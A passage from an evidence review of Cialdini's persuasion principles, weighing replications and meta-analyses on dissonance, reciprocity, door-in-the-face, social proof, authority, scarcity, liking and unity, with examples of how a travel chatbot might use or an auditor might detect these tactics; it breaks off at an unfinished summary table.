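The consistency principle also draws on cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict, and often relieve it by changing one of them. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the classic experiment. Festinger and Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a boring task was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did. The $20 group had a good reason for lying, so they had less need to change their opinion.

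Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. In the induced-compliance procedure, students write in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more discomfort and move further towards the position they argued for.

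Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They registered their methods and main analyses in advance and based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, and a third suggested other policies for the university to look into. The main analysis covered the 3,822 students who remained after exclusions. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 9.

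| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about something else, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Having a choice about whether to argue for the policy made no detectable difference to students' opinions of it. The two groups that argued for it differed by 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with a 95% interval from -0.10 to 0.04. Arguing for the policy did make a difference, as students who freely chose to do so ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else.

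They also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the students who had argued for the policy after being reminded that they could refuse, those who felt worse supported it less. That is not what one would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

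### The dispute over the replication

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the "told to write" group still felt moderately free, so they too may have felt dissonance and changed their opinions. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt rather than by which instructions they got. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom of choice moved towards it.

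In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team. They found nine earlier studies whose results were still interpreted as support for dissonance theory, although their low-choice groups had felt even freer. They also noted that the reanalysis is correlational. Students with strong views may both feel less free when they argue against those views and be less likely to change them.

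The reply is persuasive on this point. Reminding students that they could refuse raised felt freedom by two points but did not change more minds, as it should have if feeling free caused students to change their minds. The two objections are also hard to reconcile. The first requires that both groups had already passed a threshold of felt freedom, whereas Pauer and colleagues found that the remaining differences in felt freedom still mattered.

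The critics also blamed the pandemic, the length of the essays and a filler task at the start. Sleegers and colleagues answered that an effect that a short filler task can remove would rarely appear in everyday life. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (QOSHE, 2026), the Harmon-Joneses ask why anyone would replicate the 1983 article when only one of its two experiments had worked. That is a fair criticism of the choice of study, but the failed experiment is also a reason to doubt that the original effect was reliable.

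Sleegers and colleagues also reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, which averaged 17 people per condition. None was preregistered, and none had the 86 people per group needed to detect an effect of typical size for social psychology. A large null result deserves more weight than many small positive results like these.

The replication weakens the idea that a freely chosen act changes people's minds more than one they were told to perform. It does not refute the consistency principle. It measured opinions, and nobody asked the students for a second favour, so it is not direct evidence about compliance rates in foot-in-the-door or low-ball experiments. Cialdini and colleagues had already considered dissonance as an explanation of the low-ball and rejected it. Their claim that the low-ball needs a free first choice still deserves a much larger test than it has had.

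### What a designer could change

The travel chatbot asks for a thumbs-up and then immediately tries to sell a subscription. The same combination of one requester and no delay backfired in Chartrand and colleagues' study. If reactance is the problem, making the offer two days later should help. Self-perception theory gives no reason to expect a gain from waiting, and if Dolinski is right about intervening requests, the effect of the first request should fade.

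Changing the requester would help separate the explanations. Suppose a human sales agent takes over after the user has said yes to the chatbot. A change in self-image should carry over to the new conversation, so the thumbs-up should still help. A low-ball should be much less effective if the agent announces the booking fee, because the user made no promise to the agent.

Rewarding people for agreeing to the first request should weaken foot-in-the-door. A user who taps the thumbs-up to get a discount code can attribute the tap to the discount, so they have no reason to see themselves as more helpful. The low-ball doesn't need the first yes to be unrewarded, since it uses an attractive price to get that yes.

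A designer could also make the first yes more explicit, for example by asking the user to type "I'd like to subscribe" before the fee appears. All three explanations of the low-ball predict that this would increase compliance, although self-presentation predicts it only if users care how they look to a chatbot. The size of the fee probably matters more. A €6 fee on a €40 subscription is a 15% increase, while in the experiments where the cost rose by half or more, the low-ball did not increase compliance overall.

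## Reciprocity: favours, gifts and door-in-the-face

In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner described a norm of reciprocity, which holds that people should help those who have helped them. Someone making a request can use this norm in two ways. They can first give something, such as a favour or a small gift, and then ask. Or they can use what psychologists call door-in-the-face, making a large request, accepting the refusal and then asking for less, in the hope that the other person will make a concession too. Cialdini explains both by reciprocity, but researchers have mostly tested them separately, and the success of one is little reason to expect the other to work.

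### A Coke and some raffle tickets

The best-known experiment on favours is Dennis Regan's, from 1971. Its participants were 81 men at Stanford, according to *Behaviour Change* (2015). Regan first influenced how much they liked his assistant, who was posing as another participant. The assistant then gave some of them a Coke. At the end of the session he asked all the participants to buy 25-cent raffle tickets to help his old school build a gym, adding that he would get $50 if he sold the most. The Copywriter Club's *P2 2-3 Reciprocity* reports that those given a Coke bought twice as many tickets as those who weren't, and almost always spent more than the drink was worth. Regan concluded that the favour made people feel obliged, whether or not they liked the man.

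They may also have bought tickets to avoid looking ungrateful to someone who had just given them a drink. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, tested this with 166 students by varying whether the person who did the favour would find out if the student complied. The favour raised compliance even in private, so a wish to look good is at most part of the explanation.

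Favours do not always lead people to help in return. In 2006 Bartlett and DeSteno found that people who had received help gave more help in return, apparently out of gratitude. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* reports a replication of their first study that also measured indebtedness. In the replication, receiving help did not lead people to give more, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness predicted how much they helped.

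### Gifts in the post

Charities send unsolicited gifts to thousands of people at once, which allows much larger experiments. Cialdini cites a charity that reported that its response rate rose from 18% to 35% after it began enclosing address labels, but this was only a before-and-after comparison.

Falk (2004), in *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange*, randomly varied the gift in 9,846 letters that a children's charity sent in and around Zurich before Christmas 2001. Recipients were on a list with a fairly high response rate. A third of the letters contained no gift, a third contained one postcard and a third contained four. The letters described the cards as a gift from the children of Dhaka, whose schools the charity was raising money for.

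*It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Eckel, Herberich and Meer, 2016) describes a similar experiment with 139,747 former students of Texas A&M University, nearly two thirds of whom had never donated. Some letters contained a plastic luggage tag with the alumni association's logo, and others a leather one.

| Experiment | Gave after no gift | Gave after the smaller gift | Gave after the larger gift |
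|---|---|---|---|
| Falk (one or four postcards) | 12.2% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Eckel and colleagues (plastic or leather tag) | 0.47% | 0.57% | 0.97% |

The larger gift raised the share of donors by about 70% in Zurich and doubled it in Texas. (Falk's figure of 75% compares the numbers of donors, but the charity sent slightly more letters with four postcards than without a gift.) With groups of equal size, these results would correspond to an r of about .11 in Zurich and .03 in Texas. The smaller gifts had much less effect: one postcard produced a modest but statistically significant increase, and the effect of the plastic tag was not significant.

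The Zurich charity made money from its gifts, but the Texas association lost money. Four postcards cost about half a franc and brought in 8.5 extra donors per hundred letters, so each extra donor cost about 6 francs. A leather tag cost $3.59 and brought in half an extra donor per hundred letters, so each extra donor cost about $720, while the median donation was $100. Falk also checked the Zurich charity's next appeal to see whether the gifts had only made people donate sooner. Those who had received four postcards gave slightly less often than those who had received none (8.6% against 9.6%), but the difference was not significant.

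Gifts have had mixed results in person too. Eckel and colleagues describe a national park experiment by Alpizar and colleagues, in which a small gift led more people to donate but reduced the amounts they gave, mostly when donations were not anonymous. Landry and colleagues tested gifts of bookmarks and books in door-to-door fundraising. The gifts brought in more donors but did not pay for themselves. Adena, Huck and Neyse call the research on thank-you gifts inconclusive.

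Even where a gift works, people may be responding to something other than a debt. A postcard may draw attention to the appeal. Falk replies that four postcards are unlikely to attract much more attention than one, although a thicker envelope might. Eckel and colleagues promised a tag to anyone who donated, and only 0.45% did. This is some evidence for reciprocity, since the promise drew few donations but people donated more often after receiving a leather tag. But the promised tag was plastic, and enclosing a plastic tag with the letter hardly worked either. The difference between promising and enclosing the plastic tag was not quite significant.

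A travel chatbot could give every user a free itinerary at almost no cost, so even a tiny increase in subscriptions would be profitable. But users may feel they owe little for something that costs the company almost nothing, and the experiments give some support to that worry, because larger gifts worked better. A free guidebook for anyone who subscribes is closer to the promised luggage tag, so calling it reciprocity would be a mistake.

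### Obligation or liking

People may return a favour because they feel indebted, or because they have come to like the person who did it. Regan thought obligation mattered more. In *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation* (2003), Goei, Lindsey and colleagues tested both explanations with 73 women and concluded that liking mattered more.

Shaw (2008) tried to vary liking and obligation independently in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*. Students arrived for an experiment and found that it had moved. An accomplice walked them to the new room and asked them to come back afterwards to help shelve some books. On the way, the accomplice bumped into someone. When the accomplice apologised, 15 of 20 students later came back to help, compared with 10 of 20 when the accomplice swore and 8 of 20 when the accomplice said nothing.

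In the second experiment, the accomplice made a remark meant to increase the sense of obligation, a remark meant to reduce it, or no remark. Compliance was 70% after either remark and 45% without one, but none of these differences was significant. The third experiment combined the two manipulations. When the accomplice had stressed the inconvenience, six of 11 students returned if the accomplice was polite, and none of 11 did if the accomplice was rude. Shaw concluded that obligation does not produce compliance when people dislike the person who did the favour.

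That conclusion rests on very few people. Shaw also reports a version with a different order of events, in which the rude accomplice did slightly better than the polite one after stressing the inconvenience (5 of 11 against 4 of 11). Every student received the favour, so the experiments cannot show how much it contributed. People might be just as willing to shelve books for a polite stranger who had done nothing for them.

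Meineri, Dupré and colleagues offered gifts to passers-by, and then either the giver or another person made a request. The gift raised compliance in both cases, but more when the giver asked. People owe nothing to a stranger for someone else's gift, so part of the effect must have another cause, perhaps a better mood. Either obligation or liking could explain why the effect was larger for the giver.

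The effect of a favour also seems to depend on context. Shaw cites a 2001 experiment by Boster and colleagues in which a favour did not make students feel obliged to keep quiet about someone cheating in an exam. They may have seen the favour as a bribe. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) found that people feel less obliged to return favours at work than in their personal lives, partly because they doubt the other person's motives. A company's free gift seems likely to raise the same doubt.

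### Door-in-the-face in Arizona and Cologne

Cialdini and colleagues introduced door-in-the-face in 1975 with three experiments. In the first, they approached 72 students on a university campus. They asked some of them to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. After these students refused, the researchers asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. In a control group asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. The difference corresponds to an r of about .35.

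In a third group, the researchers described both requests and then asked only for the zoo trip. This was meant to test perceptual contrast, the possibility that a small request looks smaller next to a large one. These students could compare the requests without refusing anything, and 25% agreed. The result suggests that contrast is not enough. But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 50% and 25% is 12 people against 6, which just misses significance by the usual test.

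In the second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. The researchers' explanation, reciprocal concessions, predicts this. Someone who follows a large request with a smaller one seems to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. A new requester has conceded nothing. Snyder and Cunningham also used different people for the two requests, which may be why refusing a large request made people less helpful in their experiment.

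The third experiment included a control group that heard two requests of similar size, to test whether asking twice was enough to wear people down. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated this experiment at the University of Cologne. According to the researchers' account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they approached 410 people and used the same requests as in 1975. Those who had refused the large request agreed to the zoo trip more often than people in either control group, and compliance was about as high as in the original.

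This is a much better result than foot-in-the-door got in Poland and Ukraine. With about 137 people in each group, the replication had a good chance of detecting a gap of 17 percentage points. It is apparently the only direct replication so far, since FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other. Genschow and colleagues see their findings as support for reciprocal concessions, but perceptual contrast predicts the same result, because a first request of similar size does not make the second look smaller.

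Other experiments have found that door-in-the-face has no benefit, or even reduces compliance. *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (University of Texas at Austin, 2013) describes experiments in which refusing an extreme request made little difference to whether people thinking concretely agreed to a smaller one, but made people thinking abstractly less likely to agree. In Reingen and Kernan's commercial field experiment, door-in-the-face did even worse than foot-in-the-door.

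### Saying yes and following through

In a 2012 meta-analysis of the door-in-the-face technique, Feeley and colleagues found an average r of .126 for verbal compliance across 78 comparisons. For behavioural compliance, the average was .052 across 39 comparisons, which was not significantly different from zero. The University at Buffalo gave the example of someone who asks for a $500 loan and then for $20. The other person is more likely to promise the $20, but the technique is much less successful at getting them to hand it over.

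An updated review, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports average effects of .14 for verbal compliance (89 comparisons) and .08 for behavioural compliance (53 comparisons). The verbal figure is close to the .17 that Dillard and colleagues estimated for foot-in-the-door under the best conditions. Behavioural effects have grown over time, while verbal effects have not changed.

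In both reviews, the technique raises verbal compliance more when fewer people in the control group say yes. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the technique looks better when the control group happens to be unusually unhelpful. The 2025 review also finds larger effects on verbal compliance among students, who took part in both the Arizona and Cologne experiments. The reviews differ on the type of request. Feeley and colleagues found that the technique worked better for volunteering and research than for other requests, such as donations. The 2025 review finds that it increases behavioural compliance more for requests for money than for requests to volunteer.

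The drop in r from .14 for verbal compliance to .08 for behavioural compliance could arise even if people who agree under pressure from the technique are no more likely to back out than anyone else. Suppose the technique raises verbal compliance from 43% to 57%, and half of those who say yes in each group follow through. Behavioural compliance is then 28.5% with the technique and 21.5% without it. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 7, and r falls from .14 to about .08, but compliance is about a third higher with the technique at both stages.

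If the extra people who say yes are less committed than the rest, the real gain is smaller and may even be zero. We cannot tell from the averages whether this happens, especially since they come from partly different experiments. A product team needs to record both agreement and payment for the same users. If the team counts "yes, sign me up" in the chat as a success, it could keep a sales script that brings in no additional payments. Measuring payments also takes a larger experiment, because detecting the difference between 28.5% and 21.5% would take about 600 people per group, compared with about 200 for the original 14-point gap.

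Some requests only require the person to say yes. A user who agrees to let a chatbot share their data, for example, has complied as soon as the company records the answer. An auditor studying consent should therefore worry about the technique's effect on whether people say yes, even if it rarely leads to a purchase.

### Why a refusal might lead to a yes

Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, pointed out that a smaller second request is both a concession by the asker and an easier task for the other person. To try to separate the two, they telephoned 77 students about volunteering at a mental health agency. The target request was for two hours of work on a single day.

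| What came before or with the target request | Agreed | Kept an appointment to arrange the work |
|---|---|---|
| A refused request for two hours a week for two years | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| A refused request of the same length; the caller said the second job was easier for the student | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| A refused request of the same length; the caller said the second job was less advantageous to the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% |
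| Nothing | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The students responded much more to an easier task than to a sacrifice by the caller. Miller and colleagues concluded that the lighter burden on the student made the difference, and suggested perceptual contrast as the reason. Both inferences are uncertain. The control group never heard that the work was easy, so the word "easier" may have been enough without any comparison. And a caller who says that a job is less useful to them gives people less reason to do it as a favour, which could cancel out any sense of obligation. The study is still an exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses, as door-in-the-face raised actual attendance by 50 points, slightly more than it raised verbal agreement. But the door-in-the-face group had only 17 students and the control group 21.

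Contrast alone also doesn't easily explain why the effect disappeared in 1975 when a different person made the second request. Miller and colleagues reply that people may not compare requests that seem unrelated. This is possible, but it makes the contrast explanation harder to test.

The reciprocal concessions explanation also has problems. If people comply to repay a concession, a larger concession should produce more compliance, but the effect does not grow in proportion to the concession. Tusing and Dillard found in 2000 that people saw door-in-the-face conversations more as helping than as bargaining. They proposed instead that people comply out of social responsibility, because their own standard of helping others makes a reasonable request hard to refuse. The 2012 meta-analysis supported this account, partly because the technique worked for good causes. The account fits less well with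 an experiment by Ebster and Neumayr in the Austrian Alps, where more hikers bought a pound of cheese if the seller had first offered them two pounds, since people have no duty to buy cheese.

A related explanation is that people feel guilty about the first refusal, and the second request gives them a way to feel better. In a 2002 experiment, Millar asked people to record their meals for three months and then, when they refused, for four days. He told some that their refusal would harm the research, and some that the four-day diary would help just as much as the longer one. Compliance rose only among people who heard both messages. The guilt explanation predicts this result, since the second request should work only when people feel guilty and think that agreeing will make up for the refusal. Millar concluded that guilt was the sole explanation, but one experiment with deliberately strong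 messages is not enough to show that.

These explanations are hard to separate with questionnaires. When Turner and colleagues asked people about their reactions to a door-to-door appeal, those who saw it as a negotiation also tended to report guilt, and those who felt guilty tended to feel obliged. Guilt seems the most plausible main cause for charitable requests, while a concession makes more sense in the cheese sale. Contrast may contribute in both cases.

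Timing matters more for door-in-the-face than for foot-in-the-door. Guéguen and colleagues had waitresses offer dessert and, after a refusal, tea or coffee. The technique increased orders when the second offer came immediately, but not three minutes later. In a field experiment by Cann, Sherman and Elkes, people who had refused a large request were less likely to grant a moderate one 7 to 10 days later, as self-perception theory predicts.

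Door-in-the-face requires the user to refuse the first offer before hearing the second, so a pricing page that shows a €400 lifetime plan beside the €40 annual subscription doesn't use it, even if the cheaper plan looks better by comparison. The page's users are in the same position as the 1975 group that heard about both requests. To use the technique, the travel chatbot would have to offer the lifetime plan by itself, wait for the user to decline and immediately suggest the annual one. An auditor who counts every expensive offer followed by a cheaper one will overstate how often a system uses door-in-the-face.

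## Social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity: how strong the evidence is

Researchers have tested the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face techniques dozens of times with much the same script. The five principles in this section have no standard script, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have tested social proof in large field trials. Authority has one famous experiment, which nobody could ethically repeat in full. Almost nobody has tested unity as a way of getting people to say yes.

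### How a whole literature can mislead

The "but you are free" technique, which is not on Cialdini's list, shows why an average over many experiments can be a poor guide. The asker ends the request by reminding people that they may refuse, which is supposed to reduce reactance. In the first published experiment (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000), which took place in a French shopping centre, 10% of people gave bus money after a plain request and 47.5% gave after a request that included the reminder.

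*The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants, using preregistered methods. The 74 effects averaged 0.44 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 0.51), or an r of about .21. Ferguson and colleagues found the same average for foot-in-the-door. But Fillon and colleagues judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and those averaged 0.11, with an interval from -0.18 to 0.40. Nearly all the support for the technique therefore comes from studies with known weaknesses, though seven studies are too few to show that it fails.

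Fillon and colleagues also estimated that 6% of experiments on the technique, published or not, would produce a significant result. If the technique had no effect, about 5% would.

Publication bias can produce a high average effect even for a technique that does nothing. If journals print only significant results in its favour, published experiments with 50 people per group will show an average effect size of about 0.47. The experiments on "but you are free" averaged about 375 people, and at that size the same selection would produce an average nearer 0.24. If the technique does nothing, something else must also have raised the average, such as askers who knew which people would hear the reminder and spoke to them more warmly. The effect was larger face to face, which would fit this explanation, but people may also feel more pressure in person and so benefit more from the reminder.

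### Social proof

*A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested whether social proof makes hotel guests more likely to reuse their towels. The researchers randomly assigned one of two bathroom signs to each of 190 rooms in a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. The standard sign asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. The other added that almost 75% of guests who were asked to take part did so. Room attendants recorded reuse on each guest's first eligible day and found a rate of 35.1% with the standard sign and 44.1% with the other (r = .09). Goldstein and colleagues call this difference significant, but the test statistic they report gives a p-value of about .054, just above the usual .05 threshold. A larger experiment in the same hotel did find a significant difference, with 37.2% reuse for the standard sign and 44.5% for four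 signs that described what other people did.

The result did not replicate in Germany. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, put similar signs in two hotels. In the first, 81.9% of guests reused a towel after reading what others did, compared with 83.7% after the standard appeal. In the second, the figures were 76.5% and 93.3%, though only 30 guests saw the standard appeal. Before any sign went up in the second hotel, 64.3% of guests reused a towel. The signs therefore seem to have increased reuse, but telling guests about other guests did not increase it further.

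When Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 local adults to guess the rate of towel reuse, the average answer was 46%. The 75% figure should therefore have been news to guests, which makes it less likely that it failed to impress them because they already reused their towels more often than that. Bohner and Schlüter also suggest that people who care about the environment respond more to the reasons for reusing towels than to what others do. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

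Two other research teams got mixed results. At an American holiday resort, Schultz and colleagues found that describing other guests' behaviour had no effect unless the sign also said that guests thought saving energy was important. At Alpine resorts, Reese and colleagues found that describing other guests' behaviour worked no better overall than the standard appeal.

Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers combined seven hotel towel studies in *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (2016) and concluded that the data were 37 times more likely if the messages worked than if they did not. Their method treated all the guests as participants in a single experiment. Carlsson et al. (2017) object that hotels differ both in how many guests reuse towels anyway and in what share of guests saw each sign, so pooling everyone confuses differences between hotels with the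 effect of the message. Adding the third study to the pool raised the estimated effect, even though that study had found a weaker effect than either of the first two.

Carlsson et al. compared guests only within each study and got a ratio between 7 and 12, assuming that the message works equally well everywhere. The evidence becomes inconclusive if the effect may vary a little between hotels. Allowing for that variation seems safer, since the German and American results point in different directions. The first team replied in *Fixed or Random?* (2017) that researchers should average over models with and without this variation.

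The dispute is more about how certain the effect is than how large it is. In *No Need for Bayes Factors*, van der Linden and Chryst (2017) pooled the same seven studies and estimated that the message raises reuse from 50% to 56%, with an interval of 2.5 to 9.5 points for the difference. The within-study estimate by Carlsson et al. converts to almost the same difference, an r of about .06.

### Correcting the larger reviews

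Reviews of other behaviours include many more people, but the average effects they report shrink or vanish after correction for publication bias. Some of these reviews cover social comparison, which tells people how their behaviour compares with that of others, for example on an electricity bill, whereas social proof tells them only what others do.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 studies of health messages that appealed to social norms. The average effect was 0.1 standard deviations, and it disappeared after correction for publication bias.

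Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison*, reviewed 79 trials with about 1.36 million participants. Social comparison changed behaviour by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, though the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from -0.12 to 0.46. Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the trials in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison* and found moderate evidence that there was no effect. Hoppen and colleagues replied in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis* (2025), disputing both the choice of correction for publication bias and how their critics applied it.

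Research on climate-friendly behaviour shows how much the correction can change an average effect. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* combined ten meta-analyses and reported an uncorrected average of 0.31 standard deviations. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies in which nobody was paid to change their behaviour. The correction reduced the average from 0.09 to zero, and the data were 63.5 times more likely under a zero average than under a nonzero one. Three of their subgroups relate to Cialdini's principles.

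| Type of study | Number of estimates | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | 32 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Hotel towels | 18 | 0.168 | 0.023 |
| Commitment | 10 | 0.426 | 0.093 |

For social comparison and towels, the corrected data moderately favour no effect. For commitment they are inconclusive, with an interval from about -0.03 to 0.52 standard deviations, where positive values are in the desired direction.

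Hardaker and colleagues and Papakonstantinou and colleagues both used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits several models of how bias might have arisen and averages them, giving more weight to those that predict the data better. In the climate analysis, almost all the weight went to a model that tests whether less precise studies report larger effects and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Without models of this kind, the average effect was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as giving each participant more attention.

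Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* adds that the method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, first through its assumptions about likely effect sizes and then through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. Bartoš helped develop the method and co-wrote the climate paper, so the reanalyses are not fully independent. Still, if a principle had strong effects, more of the effect should remain even after a harsh correction.

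If a travel chatbot says "most visitors to Lisbon book a food tour", bookings will probably rise by a few percentage points at most, and quite possibly not at all.

### Authority

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When an apparent fellow participant gave the orders instead, only 4 of 20 did. The correlation (r) between who gave the orders and whether people continued to the maximum is about .42.

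Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated Milgram's experiment only up to 150 volts, to spare participants the worst of it. He stopped there because, in the version he used, the victim first protests at 150 volts, and 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's experiment. If 79% of them had continued to the end, about 55% of all participants would have finished, though nobody can check that estimate.

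Each of these two groups had 40 people, so the gap of 12.5 points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Obedience may not have changed since the 1960s, or it may have fallen a good deal. Burger also screened out people who seemed likely to find the procedure distressing, which could have raised or lowered the obedience rate he found.

In another condition, participants first saw someone else refuse to continue. Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)* that this did not significantly reduce obedience. If people follow the lead of those around them, obedience should have fallen, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

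These experiments are about obeying orders, while Cialdini's principle also covers trusting experts. A chatbot that cites a doctor's opinion isn't giving an order. Milgram's shocks also rose in steps of 15 volts, so people who had just given 135 volts may have found it hard to explain why 150 was too much. If so, they continued as much out of consistency as out of deference to authority. When the scientist gave his orders by telephone, only about one person in five obeyed fully. A person in charge who is physically present can get people to do things they find repugnant, but this is poor evidence of how much more persuasive a credential makes a sales message.

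### Scarcity

In 1975 Worchel, Lee and Adewole asked students to taste and rate a biscuit from a jar that held either ten or two. Students rated the biscuits from the jar of two as more desirable and more valuable but, as Cialdini points out in *Influence*, not as better tasting. Ratings were highest when students first saw a full jar and then learned that other participants had eaten most of the biscuits. That version combines scarcity with social proof, since students also learned that the biscuits were popular.

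The experiment measured ratings rather than purchases, and much of the later research has the same limitation. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 effects from 131 studies, but the outcome was people's stated intention to buy. The best tactic depended on the product, so a message about high demand may suit one product and a limited edition another. Door-in-the-face had a much smaller effect on actions than on promises, which suggests that designers should heavily discount results based on ratings or intentions.

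Retailers' own tests suggest smaller effects. In *What works in e-commerce*, Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017) analysed 6,700 online experiments run with Qubit's software. They estimated that low-stock messages raised revenue per visitor by 2.9%, social proof by 2.3% and countdown timers or similar urgency messages by 1.5%. If 3% of visitors normally buy and order size doesn't change, a 2.9% gain raises the share who buy to about 3.09%, which is a correlation (r) below .003 between seeing the message and buying.

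Qubit had an interest in showing that website changes are worthwhile, but it had little reason to publish such modest numbers if it could have defended larger ones. Also, no journal editors filtered failures out of the collection. Scarcity messages probably increase sales, but by too little for an ordinary psychology experiment to detect.

### Liking

In an experiment on similarity that Burger and colleagues published in 2004, a student asked another participant to read an eight-page essay and write comments on it by the next day. When the two had just discovered that they shared a birthday, 62.2% agreed, compared with 34.2% otherwise (r = .28). Liking is a natural explanation, because a shared birthday is no reason to think that someone is competent or will return the favour. However, the experiment was small, like most of its kind.

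Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008) combined many studies of similarity and attraction and found an average correlation of .47, although actual similarity made no reliable difference to attraction in existing relationships. The studies measured how much people liked someone, not whether they did what that person asked, so they support the link between similarity and liking but not the link between liking and compliance.

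Compliments also seem to increase compliance, but perhaps through reciprocity rather than liking. Grant, Fabrigar and Lim (2010) found that people were more likely to grant a request after receiving a compliment, and that increased liking did not explain the effect. Their results suggested that people complied to return the compliment. An auditor who finds a chatbot praising a user's taste in hotels just before making an offer should therefore record the praise before deciding which principle it belongs to.

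People tend to like those who resemble them, but most of the evidence that this makes them say yes to requests comes from small experiments with students.

### Unity

To test whether being "one of us" matters beyond being "like us", an experimenter would have to vary whether the other person counts as "one of us" while keeping everything else about them the same.

In 2005, Levine and colleagues recruited Manchester United supporters and had each of them write about supporting the team. On the way to another building, each supporter saw a runner fall and apparently hurt his ankle. They helped him in 12 of 13 cases when he wore a United shirt, in 3 of 10 when he wore a Liverpool shirt and in 4 of 12 when he wore a plain one. In a second experiment, United supporters wrote about being football fans in general. They helped in 8 of 10 cases when the runner wore a United shirt, in 7 of 10 when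 he wore a Liverpool shirt and in 2 of 9 when he wore a plain one. Thinking of a group that included Liverpool fans seems to have made the supporters more likely to help one.

Unity predicts this result, but liking could also explain it if thinking about football made rival fans seem more likeable. The experimenters did not rule this out. The runner also never asked for help, so the experiments tested helping rather than compliance.

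Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) reviewed experiments on cooperation, many of them games played for money, and found that people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more (r of about .16) with members of their own group. Self-interest may explain part of this difference, since people also expect members of their own group to cooperate with them.

The second towel experiment by Goldstein and colleagues is less encouraging. Its four signs attributed towel reuse to fellow guests, fellow citizens, men and women, or earlier guests in the same room. A separate group of 53 people rated being a citizen, a man or woman, or someone who cares about the environment as far more important to their identity (an average of 5.1 out of 7) than being a guest in a particular room (2.0). If an important shared identity makes people comply, the sign about citizens should have led to more reuse than the sign about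 the room. Instead, 49.3% of guests reused towels after seeing the sign about the room, and 43.5% did after seeing the one about citizens.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest that sharing something unusual, even something trivial, may create a bond. The same-room advantage isn't reliable, because in the first German hotel, signs about guests in the same room did significantly worse than signs about hotel guests in general (78.0% against 85.6%). Unity may well influence whom people help, but nobody has yet shown that it has any effect beyond that of liking when someone makes a request.

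### The seven principles compared

The effect sizes below are values of r unless otherwise stated. The last column rates the strength of the evidence for an effect on compliance, not the size of that effect.

| Principle | Best evidence | Typical size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
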